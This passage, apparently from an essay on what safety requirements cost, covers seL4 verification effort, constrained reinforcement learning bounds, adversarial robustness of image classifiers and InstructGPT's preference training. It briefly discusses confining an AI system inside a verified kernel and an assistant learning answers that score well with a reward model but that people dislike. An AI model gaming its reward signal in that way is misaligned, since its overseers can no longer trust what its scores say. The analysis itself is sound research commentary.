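Aviation provides a second measurement. The standard DO-178B grades software by how bad a failure would be, and stricter grades require more rigorous work. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, reproduces figures for industry experience from a report on aviation software costs:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Lines per working day |
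|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 3–12 |
| B | Hazardous | 8–20 |
| C | Major | 15–40 |
| D | Minor | 25–64 |

Programmers at level D write about 8.3 times as many lines per day as those at level A at the slow end of their ranges, and 5.3 times as many at the fast end. Some of that difference may come from the software, since programs that can crash an aircraft may be harder to write. Koopman also says that experienced teams can write very solid software on which no lives depend at up to 16 lines per day. Writing the same number of lines at level A takes between 1.3 and 5.3 times as long as it would at 16 lines per day.

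The two measurements agree fairly well. At 220 working days a year, the whole seL4 project produced 1.7 lines of C per person per day. The estimated repeat would produce about five, which is within the range for level A.

Yudkowsky's claim that NASA paid 100 times the usual price per line for some almost bug-free code is far above these ratios. A hundred times $64 would be $6,400 per line, more than six times the $1,000 rule of thumb for high-level certification. The claim could be true if the usual code cost only $10 per line, since a hundred times that is $1,000. Without both prices it remains unconfirmed, and it shouldn't serve as a typical figure for careful engineering.

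### Slower responses

Verification also makes the kernel slower. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so developers judge a microkernel by how many processor cycles a message takes. The verified version of seL4 needs 227 cycles, about 21% more than the 188 needed by the fastest unverified version. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster version correct, but they don't think every small gain is worth a new proof.

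The loss is larger when a device needs an urgent response from the kernel. The team can guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, and they believe about 60 would be possible without verification. That would require letting the kernel pause in the middle of complicated operations, when many invariants are temporarily false. Proving that each pause is safe would be hard and laborious, so they accept the slower response. It is fast enough for most applications, but not for some systems with strict deadlines.

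The performance overhead has fallen a lot since the 1970s, when a project at UCLA had to simplify its kernel so much for verification that the kernel ran about ten times slower.

### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of the code. After every change, the seL4 team's computers recheck all the proofs and identify the parts that no longer hold. People then have to repair those parts.

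Small improvements that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new operation that combined existing ones also took a day to write, but about a week to verify. Much larger additions, including support for interrupts and separate memory spaces, took several person-months to write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Adding a single-use permission to reply to a message changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions that proofs all over the kernel relied on. Repairing those proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The effort needed to verify a change therefore depends much more on how many invariants it disturbs than on its length. A verified kernel does avoid one ordinary kind of change, which is fixing bugs in its implementation.

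This overhead recurs with each change, but nothing in these examples makes it compound. It can still grow with the size of the system. Heiser writes that verification effort rises roughly with the square of the size of the code. If so, a kernel ten times as long would need about a hundred times as much proof work. If the effort of writing code rises only in proportion to its length, proof would take up a growing share of the total work, the reverse of Christiano's goal for alignment. Developers can avoid this by dividing a system into parts and verifying them separately, but this is difficult in a microkernel because its parts depend so heavily on one another.

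Some later verification has taken much less effort. At the seL4 Summit in 2025, Gerwin Klein reported that the share of Arm platforms (computers that use a common family of processors) for which seL4 is verified had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. The team had also added one platform without any new proof work. For changes of this kind, nearly all the proof work has to be done only once.

### Proofs written by language models

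Almost all of the cost of verification is skilled labour. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write the proofs it requires. He argues that for most systems the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs. He expects language models to change this.

Heiser's group had already tried to reduce the labour with a programming language called Cogent, which generates C code together with a proof that the C is correct. In a small trial on a file system, verification took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the group's Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as handwritten ones.

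Writing proofs is a good task for a language model because a program such as Isabelle rejects any invalid step. The model can guess repeatedly, and its mistakes waste only computation. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle and tested on theorems from seL4. A small language model, trained on existing proofs, suggests the next step. Other software repairs steps that fail, searches for counterexamples to rule out steps that can't lead to a proof, and tries to finish the proof if the model gets stuck. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems. An earlier project with fine-tuned models had proved 88 out of 1,077, or about 8%. When experts worked with the new system, their proof-writing effort fell by 71.1% on average.

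If that saving applied to all six person-years of proof in the estimated repeat, the proof would take about 1.7 person-years. The verified kernel would then take 3.7, slightly less than SLOCCount's estimate for an unverified one. The real saving would probably be smaller, because He and colleagues gave their system theorems that people had already stated. A new project would first have to write the specification and discover the invariants, and it would lack the roughly 20,000 proved statements that seL4 had accumulated.

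General-purpose models have improved quickly at this work. He and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a seL4 theorem that experts had proved in three steps, and both failed, partly because they cited statements that didn't exist. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* then reported better results with Claude Opus 4.6 working as a coding agent. Under Paraskevopoulou's guidance, it wrote all the code for a substantial proof about part of a compiler. Experts had taken several months to write a closely related proof, but the agent could use theirs as a template. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the verification language F\*, says that agents can now produce hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

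Together these results suggest that the ratios from 2009 are now too high for ordinary software. They don't yet provide replacement ratios, because none of them measures the total effort of specifying, building and proving a new kernel. People also still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, because Isabelle checks only whether the proof is valid.

### Why a neural network is different

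The seL4 team could write down what every operation should do and check each line of code against that description. A trained neural network's behaviour comes from a huge number of weights that nobody chose individually, rather than from lines of code. Nobody has a complete formal description of a helpful and harmless answer to every possible question, and making proofs easier to write doesn't supply one. The ratio of two or ten therefore can't be applied to making a language model safe.

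A verified kernel can still limit the damage that an unverified program does. Boeing used seL4 on the mission computer of an experimental helicopter, where it separated critical functions from a copy of the Linux operating system. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports that professional attackers with full control of that Linux system couldn't break out of it or disrupt the rest of the computer. This arrangement reduces the work of verification because engineers verify only the kernel and a few small components, not the millions of other lines of code.

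Developers could confine an AI system in the same way, and the kernel would enforce limits on which files and devices it could reach. But the protection would cover only access. A system allowed to send messages could still send a harmful one, because the kernel's specification does not cover what messages mean.

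## A learner that must stay within a cost limit

Engineers can't check a trained system line by line, the way the seL4 team checked its kernel. But mathematicians have calculated how much more data the simplest kind of learner needs to stay within a safety limit. The amount depends on whether the limit is strict or relaxed, and on how much room it leaves the learner.

### Decision processes with and without a limit

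A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of making decisions step by step when the outcomes are uncertain. It has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for which state comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the warehouse robot, the state could be its position and the positions of the people nearby, the actions could be directions of travel, and the reward could be progress towards the right shelf.

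A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of fixed length, such as a delivery of 100 steps. The learner doesn't know at first how its actions change the state, so it estimates this by acting. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes.

A constrained Markov decision process also attaches a cost to each action in each state. The robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends within a metre of a person. The problem is then to

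maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b,

where b is the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, even a strict version allows bad episodes. If b is 10, the robot may spend 10 steps near people in every delivery, or 100 steps in one delivery out of ten and none in the rest.

### How much more data the limit requires

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many episodes are enough to learn a good policy. Their formulas use five quantities:

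- S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, so neither total can exceed H.
- ε (epsilon) is the permitted error. The learner's expected reward must come within ε of the best that any policy can earn while meeting the limit.
- ζ (zeta) is the room that the limit leaves, which is b minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

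A relaxed requirement lets the expected cost exceed b by up to ε. The learner then needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same order as a learner with no limit. A strict requirement doesn't let the expected cost exceed b, and the learner needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes. Both guarantees hold with high probability. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so a learner with a relaxed limit could still need several times as many episodes as one with no limit.

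Dividing the strict formula by the relaxed one gives H²/ζ². For episodes of 100 steps, the strict requirement takes 4 times as many episodes if ζ is 50, 100 times as many if ζ is 10, and 10,000 times as many if ζ is 1.

The factor of 4 is rarely available in practice. Costs can't be negative, so the room ζ can't be larger than the limit b, and a room of 50 is possible only if the robot may spend at least half its steps near people. With a limit of 10, the factor is at least 100, and it grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. The formula doesn't apply when the limit is exactly zero, so the theorem offers no guarantee for agents trained with that limit, as in *SB-TRPO* (2025).

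### Why the strict limit takes more data

The learner can only estimate what each policy costs. The relaxed requirement lets the policy exceed the limit by ε, so an error of ε in that estimate is acceptable. Under the strict requirement, the learner has to aim below the limit b, at b − Δ, where the margin Δ covers the error in its estimate.

A wide margin below the cost limit reduces reward. The robot can keep its average cost at least a margin Δ below the limit by following the most cautious policy, whose cost is ζ below the limit, on a fraction Δ/ζ of deliveries and the best permitted policy on the rest. Each cautious delivery loses at most H in reward, so the average loss is at most HΔ/ζ. Liu and colleagues set Δ = ζε/(2H), which keeps this loss to at most ε/2. With H at 100 and ε at 1, the margin is 0.25 if ζ is 50 and 0.005 if ζ is 1.

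The learner therefore has to estimate costs 2H/ζ times more precisely, to within about Δ instead of ε. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. Squaring 2H/ζ gives 4H²/ζ², which is the earlier ratio apart from the constant 4.

No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) constructed problems so similar that a tiny error in the estimated cost makes the best policy appear to exceed the cost limit. They proved that any algorithm needs about this much data to tell the problems apart, even with a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. Liu and colleagues' learner has to reach a state before it can try an action there, so its task is at least as hard. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for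 Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that the dependence on 1/ζ² is also unavoidable in tasks that continue indefinitely. The learner needs to know ζ to set its margin, but Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two with less data than the main task requires.

An engineer can avoid the extra episodes by accepting less reward. If she gives a relaxed learner a limit of b − ε, its policy may exceed that limit by ε and still meet the real limit b. By the same mixing argument, she loses at most ε + Hε/ζ in reward. With H at 100, ε at 1 and ζ at 50, that is at most 3 out of a possible 100. With ζ at 1, the bound is 101, so she might lose all the reward. Strict safety therefore requires many extra episodes mainly when the limit leaves little room and the customer also insists on nearly the best possible reward.

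### Many limits at once

A real robot has many limits, including those on its speed, battery temperature and distance from each person. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits. In their formula, for a problem with 100 states, five actions, 100 steps and a 5% chance of failure, going from one limit to 1,000 raises the data needed by only about a third. The same observations of how the robot moves can be used to estimate all the limited quantities, and the extra data only guards against one of the many estimates being badly wrong.

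This result applies to relaxed limits. Under strict limits, each additional limit can also rule out some policies and leave less room to meet all the limits, which could make the amount of data needed grow much faster.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas measure development overhead by how much data the learner needs. They don't include performance overhead, because they compare the learner with the best policy that meets the limit. For example, if the robot can avoid people only by standing still, the learner may discover this quickly, but the robot will then deliver nothing.

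The strict guarantee also covers only the final policy. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues point out that a learner violates its limits while it is learning, so a robot that learns among people could hurt them before it meets the requirement. In the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, the final policy is a random mixture of the policies the learner used during learning. The mixture meets the limit on average, but some of its policies may exceed it.

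The number of states has to be finite, and small enough for the learner to visit them. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image can take more than 10^29,000 values, so the formulas are useless for a robot that treats each camera image as a separate state. Neural networks avoid this problem by treating similar images similarly, but the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

Researchers also have to define the cost function, which is easy for the distance between a robot and a person but much harder for the harm in a paragraph of advice. They can infer it from people's preferences, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), or have another model score the behaviour. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes how such a scorer failed during the training of a model that answers questions about images. The scorer overstated the model's refusal rate by 16 percentage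 points, so training kept discouraging refusals even though the model was wrongly refusing only 2% of the time. Harmful answers fell only from 8.9% to 7.6%.

### Experiments with neural networks

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared constrained and unconstrained training on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained neural-network agents with seven methods that take costs into account and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that ignores them. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and the cost limit was 25 per episode. Several of the seven methods penalize cost with a weight that rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. The algorithm by Liu and colleagues does the same.

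The table below compares PPO's reward with the highest reward among constrained methods whose average cost stayed below 25. The percentages are calculated from the rewards that Tomilin and colleagues report.

| Task | Change in reward, easiest level | Change in reward, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target, avoiding hazards | 0% | −18% |
| Walk with some feet off the ground | −1% | −99% |
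| Move between targets, avoiding hazards | −6% | +118% |
| Circle a point without leaving the arena | −10% | −55% |
| Reach around hazards with a robot arm | −14% | −39% |
| Run under a speed limit | −55% | −65% |
| Move forward under a low ceiling | −7% | −29% |
| Walk without stepping on hazards | +11% | −61% |

In the last two tasks, PPO already stayed within the limit at the easiest level, so those two differences come from the training methods. In the other six, the loss at that level was at most 14%, except under the speed limit, where the agent earns its reward largely by going fast. Most losses were much larger at the hardest level. The six-legged walking agent had to keep four legs in the air. The constrained agents met the limit by barely moving.

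The constrained agent earned 118% more than PPO, which is a negative overhead. This result depends on the baseline, because PPO could have found the same policy but settled on a worse one.

Choosing the best of seven methods after seeing the results understates the overhead for a developer who has to pick one in advance. On the easiest block-pushing task, the penalty-based method PPOLag earned 59% less reward than PPO. But when the researchers changed one general training setting, PPOLag's reward rose from about 25 to 81, well above the 64.5 that PPO had earned without that change. Some of the reward that seems to be lost to safety requirements may therefore be lost to poor tuning.

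Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit for PPOLag. Tightening it from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than loosening it to 35 gained. For the best possible policies, the theory predicts that tightening the limit loses at least as much reward as loosening it by the same amount gains. An agent that uses the best policy for a limit of 15 half the time and the best policy for 35 the other half has an average cost of at most 25, so the best reward at 25 is at least halfway between the best rewards at 15 and 35. In most of the speed-limit tasks studied in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), changing the permitted cost made little difference to the reward. The speed limit itself could still greatly reduce the reward, since an agent that must obey it nearly all the time gains little from a few more fast steps.

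In practice, learners can exceed these limits during training. According to *SteinGate* (2026), price-based methods spend long periods of training above the limit. In the speed-limit task, one method in the *CRAX* comparison exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average during training, although it finished within it. A lower average cost may not make catastrophes less frequent. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), one method finished training with an average cost of 25.6, compared with 43.0 for PPOLag, but 200 test episodes showed no detectable difference in how often catastrophes happened.

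Some comparisons using larger models have been more favourable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, which reduced safety costs while maintaining task success. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trained a language model to make decisions as a family doctor would. Constrained training raised its diagnostic accuracy by 11.8 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning and improved its safety scores. The model still missed 82.1% of the cases it should have referred to a specialist, so the constraints improved its performance without making it safe.

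### The argument that safe policies are too rare to find

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that machine learning can't produce a safe and highly capable AI, partly because almost no policies are safe. In one version of the argument, a policy is a rule that answers yes or no to each input of m binary digits. There are 2^m inputs, so there are 2^(2^m) policies. If only one is safe, it is one of 65,536 when m is 4 and one of about 10^308 when m is 10.

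Competent rules are just as rare as safe ones. Only one of those 10^308 rules correctly identifies which ten-digit binary numbers are prime, but a programmer can write it in a few lines. If rarity made a rule impossible to build, ordinary competence would be impossible too, so the count can't measure how much difficulty safety adds. The count also applies only when there is a single safe rule. If ten of the 1,024 inputs are dangerous and have one safe answer each, and any answer is safe for the others, one rule in 1,024 is safe.

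A second version concerns the space of all possible settings of a neural network's weights. Yao claims that the safe settings have zero volume in this space, as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper. Training follows a path through the space, and a "generic" path would almost never meet them. But developers adjust the weights step by step to reduce a measured error, which can include a penalty for harm, so the path isn't generic. Training of this kind can head towards a target with no volume, just as a ball released in a bowl rolls towards the lowest point, which has no area.

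The claim of zero volume also fails for constrained decision processes in which the most cautious policy is below the limit by some margin ζ. Slightly different policies are then below the limit too, and together they fill a positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random had a probability of harm below 1%, so someone picking at random would find one in about 270 attempts. Yao could answer that the share of safe policies shrinks as systems become more complex, but the share of competent ones shrinks too.

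The more relevant question is how many competent policies are safe, and *CRAX* provides evidence on this. PPO, which was trained only for reward, stayed within the cost limit in three of the 24 combinations of task and level. PPOLag, whose training also took cost into account, did so in 23, although it achieved very little in some of them.

Yao's argument about data is stronger. A learner needs about a million trials on average to see one example of a disaster that happens once in a million trials, unless somebody can simulate the disaster or describe it in advance. Yao also requires safety on every possible input, including any an adversary searches for, which a limit on average cost doesn't guarantee.

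## Image classifiers that must resist altered inputs

An image classifier is a program that identifies what a picture shows. A warehouse robot might use one to tell a person from a stack of boxes. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures, but changes too small for a person to notice can make them wrong. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. For about a decade, they have tried to train classifiers that are right on every slightly altered version of a picture.

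Many of the measurements use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers per picture. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers that resist alteration, includes an ordinary network for comparison. It correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test pictures. When testers search for small changes that cause errors, they find one for every picture, so the network's accuracy on altered pictures is 0%.

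### Every nearby picture

Let x be the list of numbers in a picture, y the correct label and f(x) the classifier's answer. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures for which f(x) = y. Robust accuracy is the share for which

f(x′) = y for every x′ in which no number differs from x by more than ε.

On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255. This means each of a picture's 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the unaltered picture is one of the versions the classifier has to classify correctly.

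A picture fails this requirement if the classifier gets even one nearby version wrong, whereas a limit on average cost lets good results make up for a bad one. If each number in the picture can change by any whole amount from −8 to +8, it has 17 possible values, and a typical picture has about 10^3,780 nearby versions. Thousands of random trials without an error, like the robot's test trips, would show only that misleading versions are rare, and someone who searches for one might still find it.

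Testers can't try every altered version of a picture, so they search for ones that the classifier gets wrong. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better search may lower. A proof would remove this doubt. RobustBench lists one network, from 2020, with a partial proof of robustness. The proof covers 32.24% of test pictures, but the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 44.73%. The network has just five layers, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a provably robust classifier would lose today.

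### Training on the worst version

The main defence is adversarial training. In ordinary training, a computer runs a picture through the network, measures the error, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. Adversarial training adds a search:

1. The computer takes a picture from the training set.
2. It searches within distance ε for the version that the current network handles worst, usually in ten rounds.
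3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that version. Many methods also count the error on the original.
4. It moves to the next picture and searches again, because the adjusted network has different weak points.

The aim is to minimise the average, over all training pictures, of the largest error within distance ε of each one.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated how much computation the search for an altered picture adds to each training step. If running one picture through the network takes one unit of computation, working backwards to all the weights takes about two more, so an ordinary step takes three. Each search round takes about two units, so ten rounds take 20. Their method also runs the original picture once before the search, which takes one unit, and then trains on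 both the original and the altered version, which takes six. The total is 27 units, nine times the ordinary amount. With k rounds the multiple is (2k + 7)/3, so even one round triples the computation.

This is development overhead. The finished classifier takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network of the same size.

Some methods need less computation, but they can fail abruptly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that lost its robustness in about half of its training runs. After the researchers added a safeguard, all four runs succeeded, with an average robust accuracy of 50.45% on a small network. The only method in their comparison that did better searched in several rounds and needed several times as much computation.

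### How many more examples

Robust classifiers may also need more training pictures. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied this in a simple statistical model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each "picture" is a list of d numbers from one of two classes. The numbers in the first class vary around a fixed pattern, and those in the second vary around the same pattern with every sign reversed. The pattern's values are about 1 in size, while the random noise in each number can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). For d = 3,072, d^(1/4) is about 7.4. A single number therefore reveals very little about the class, but thousands of them together can reveal it.

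A classifier can reach 99% accuracy on unaltered pictures with just one labelled example. It multiplies each number in the example by the matching number in a new picture and adds up the products. If the total is positive, it puts the new picture in the same class as the example.

However, the example it uses as a template is mostly noise. Changing each number in the new picture by ε can shift the total by ε times the summed sizes of the template's numbers, and noise makes those sizes large. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n and leaves the pattern intact. For an ε that isn't extremely small, the average becomes a robust template once n is of the order of

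ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, however much computation it uses. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any method's robust accuracy is close to 50%, which is what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. This is because the learner's best estimate of the pattern is so faint that changes of size ε can cancel it.

For a picture of 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55, so at a fixed ε the robust classifier needs on the order of 55 times as many examples as the ordinary one, leaving out ε² and a constant. The lower bound divides this by the logarithm of d, which is about 8, so the figure could be nearer 7. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples d, which doubles the number of examples the robust classifier needs. These figures show how the gap grows, but they aren't forecasts for real photographs.

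The gap disappears for some kinds of data. If every number in the original is either −1 or +1, the classifier can round each altered number to the nearer value. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough again. The handwritten digits in MNIST, another standard set, are almost entirely black and white. Adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robust accuracy. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have many intermediate colours.

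Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on parts of three real image sets. Robust classification needed significantly more training pictures than ordinary classification to reach the same accuracy. This was clearest in a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, where ordinary accuracy stopped rising well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, the network was large enough to learn to classify nearly all its training pictures correctly even after they were altered. On new pictures, its accuracy was about 87% without alteration but only 47% with it.

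### When more data widens the gap

More examples don't necessarily help a robust classifier catch up with an ordinary one on unaltered pictures. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares robust and ordinary learners in a similar two-class model, using a loss that is easier to analyse than accuracy. The ordinary learner uses every number in the input, while the robust learner ignores any number whose average signal in the training data is smaller than ε, because an alteration could reverse that signal.

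If the true signal is weaker than ε, the signal measured from only a few examples may still exceed ε by chance, and the robust learner then uses it. With more examples, the measurement becomes more accurate and the robust learner drops the signal, even though it would have helped on unaltered pictures. Meanwhile, the ordinary learner becomes more likely to use the signal correctly, so the gap between the two learners' performance on unaltered pictures keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

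If the signal is slightly stronger than ε, the gap grows at first and eventually closes. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the formula shows that the gap grows for at least the first 18 examples when ε is 0.9, and for at least the first 36 when ε is 0.99. Moving ε closer to 1 can make this growing stage as long as one likes.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that more training data can make a robust learner perform worse on unaltered inputs. When ε, the size of the alterations the learner is trained to resist, was small, more data always helped. For intermediate values, more data helped, then hurt, then helped again, and for large values it hurt almost from the start.

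These results are consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues, who asked how much data robust accuracy requires. But they show that a developer can't assume more data will eliminate the loss of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, though, extra pictures have improved both robust and ordinary accuracy. RobustBench lists two versions of a large network that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020, one with extra data and one without. The extra data raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and ordinary accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

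### Adding computation

By 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had reached 71%, and many of the best models were large networks from well-funded industrial laboratories. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much further computation could take it. They trained 320 models, varying the size of the network, the number of search rounds and other choices. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation rose roughly as

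accuracy = 50.86 × (computation)^0.01.

Using ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.02. This would raise a classifier's accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%, while its electricity bill would grow almost ninefold.

This estimate was probably too pessimistic about what developers could achieve, because it was based on a limited supply of pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic pictures (made by another AI system), while the leading model of the time used 50 million. They noted that returns were much better with synthetic data. They also couldn't fully reproduce one published result. The original developers had reported 63.58%, but the same recipe gave 59.92%, so some of the reported progress may depend on details of the training set-up.

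Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, varied the supply and quality of pictures as well. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training pictures, so they generated up to 100 million synthetic ones at several levels of quality. From 238 training runs, they fitted formulas for the error that remains after training. The simplest, for perfect synthetic pictures, is

error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

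where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither can reduce E.

The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same computation, was about one percentage point more robust. Part of the extra computation that robustness seemed to require was therefore due to inefficient training. Using more computation and 300 million different synthetic pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 73.71%, with an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered pictures.

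They estimated that reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is nearly a billion times as much computation as their best model took, which was just over 10^21 operations. An extrapolation that long is very uncertain, and a better training method could make it irrelevant.

The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited resources. To find out why, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best model had got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. Some alterations had changed what the picture showed, and in one case people no longer saw the horse that the label named. The team judged 727 pictures invalid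 for such reasons. Excluding them raised the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The human study was small, but it revealed a flaw in the requirement. Under the formal definition, a change of at most ε never alters the correct answer, but for some pictures it does. As with the seL4 kernel, the value of meeting the specification depends on how good the specification is. Part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% therefore comes from the definition rather than the classifier.

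### The record in 2026

The table shows the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of any RobustBench entry up to each year. The 2024 model was still at the top of the leaderboard in April 2026.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
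| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| April 2026 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the first two years and by about eight in the next four, and has not risen on this leaderboard since. Developers may have stopped submitting models, so the lack of new entries doesn't prove that nobody has done better. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% ordinary accuracy.

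A modified version of the leading CIFAR-10 model appeared to beat the record, scoring 75.28% on the standard tests, but a search adapted to its design reduced the score to 73.10%, which erased the improvement. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such outside checks because developers might otherwise tune their defences to the standard tests.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

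Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies that baseline for 186 models on RobustBench. The table shows the average loss of ordinary accuracy in percentage points. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, ε is half as large.

| Image set | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar design | Against exactly the same design |
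|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These averages include weak models from the early years. The current CIFAR-10 record holder is wrong on 6.3% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. It makes only about 20% more mistakes than the ordinary network listed on RobustBench, which is wrong on 5.2%, but that network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic pictures. A fair baseline would be the record holder's own design, trained on the same pictures without the search. Bunzel found no published accuracy for that design with ordinary training, even without the extra pictures.

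Developers can recover some of the lost ordinary accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method on RobustBench that does this, reaches 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy. A robust network of the design it uses, trained on the same number of synthetic pictures, scores 93.25% and 70.69% by itself. The combination gains about two points of ordinary accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, but it requires running two networks on every picture.

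## Language-model assistants trained on human preferences

A request for a short story has no single correct answer, so developers of language-model assistants can't count mistakes as they could for a classifier on CIFAR-10, where every picture has a correct label. Instead, they ask people which of several answers they prefer, and use these judgements both to train the model and to measure it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, a model it had trained to predict text from the internet, to produce InstructGPT.

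### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used their work in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
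3. The assistant answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a number. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance that a person will prefer that answer, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, the assistant may learn to give answers that score well but that people dislike. OpenAI limited this by subtracting a penalty from the score when the assistant drifted too far from the model produced in step 1.

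In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3. Both models have 175 billion parameters. When GPT-3 also received examples of good answers to follow, contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

One example that Ouyang and colleagues chose helps explain why. Someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, as a web page of writing exercises might, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Compared with GPT-3, then, InstructGPT had a negative performance overhead on the work customers wanted done.

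### Lower benchmark scores, and a partial repair

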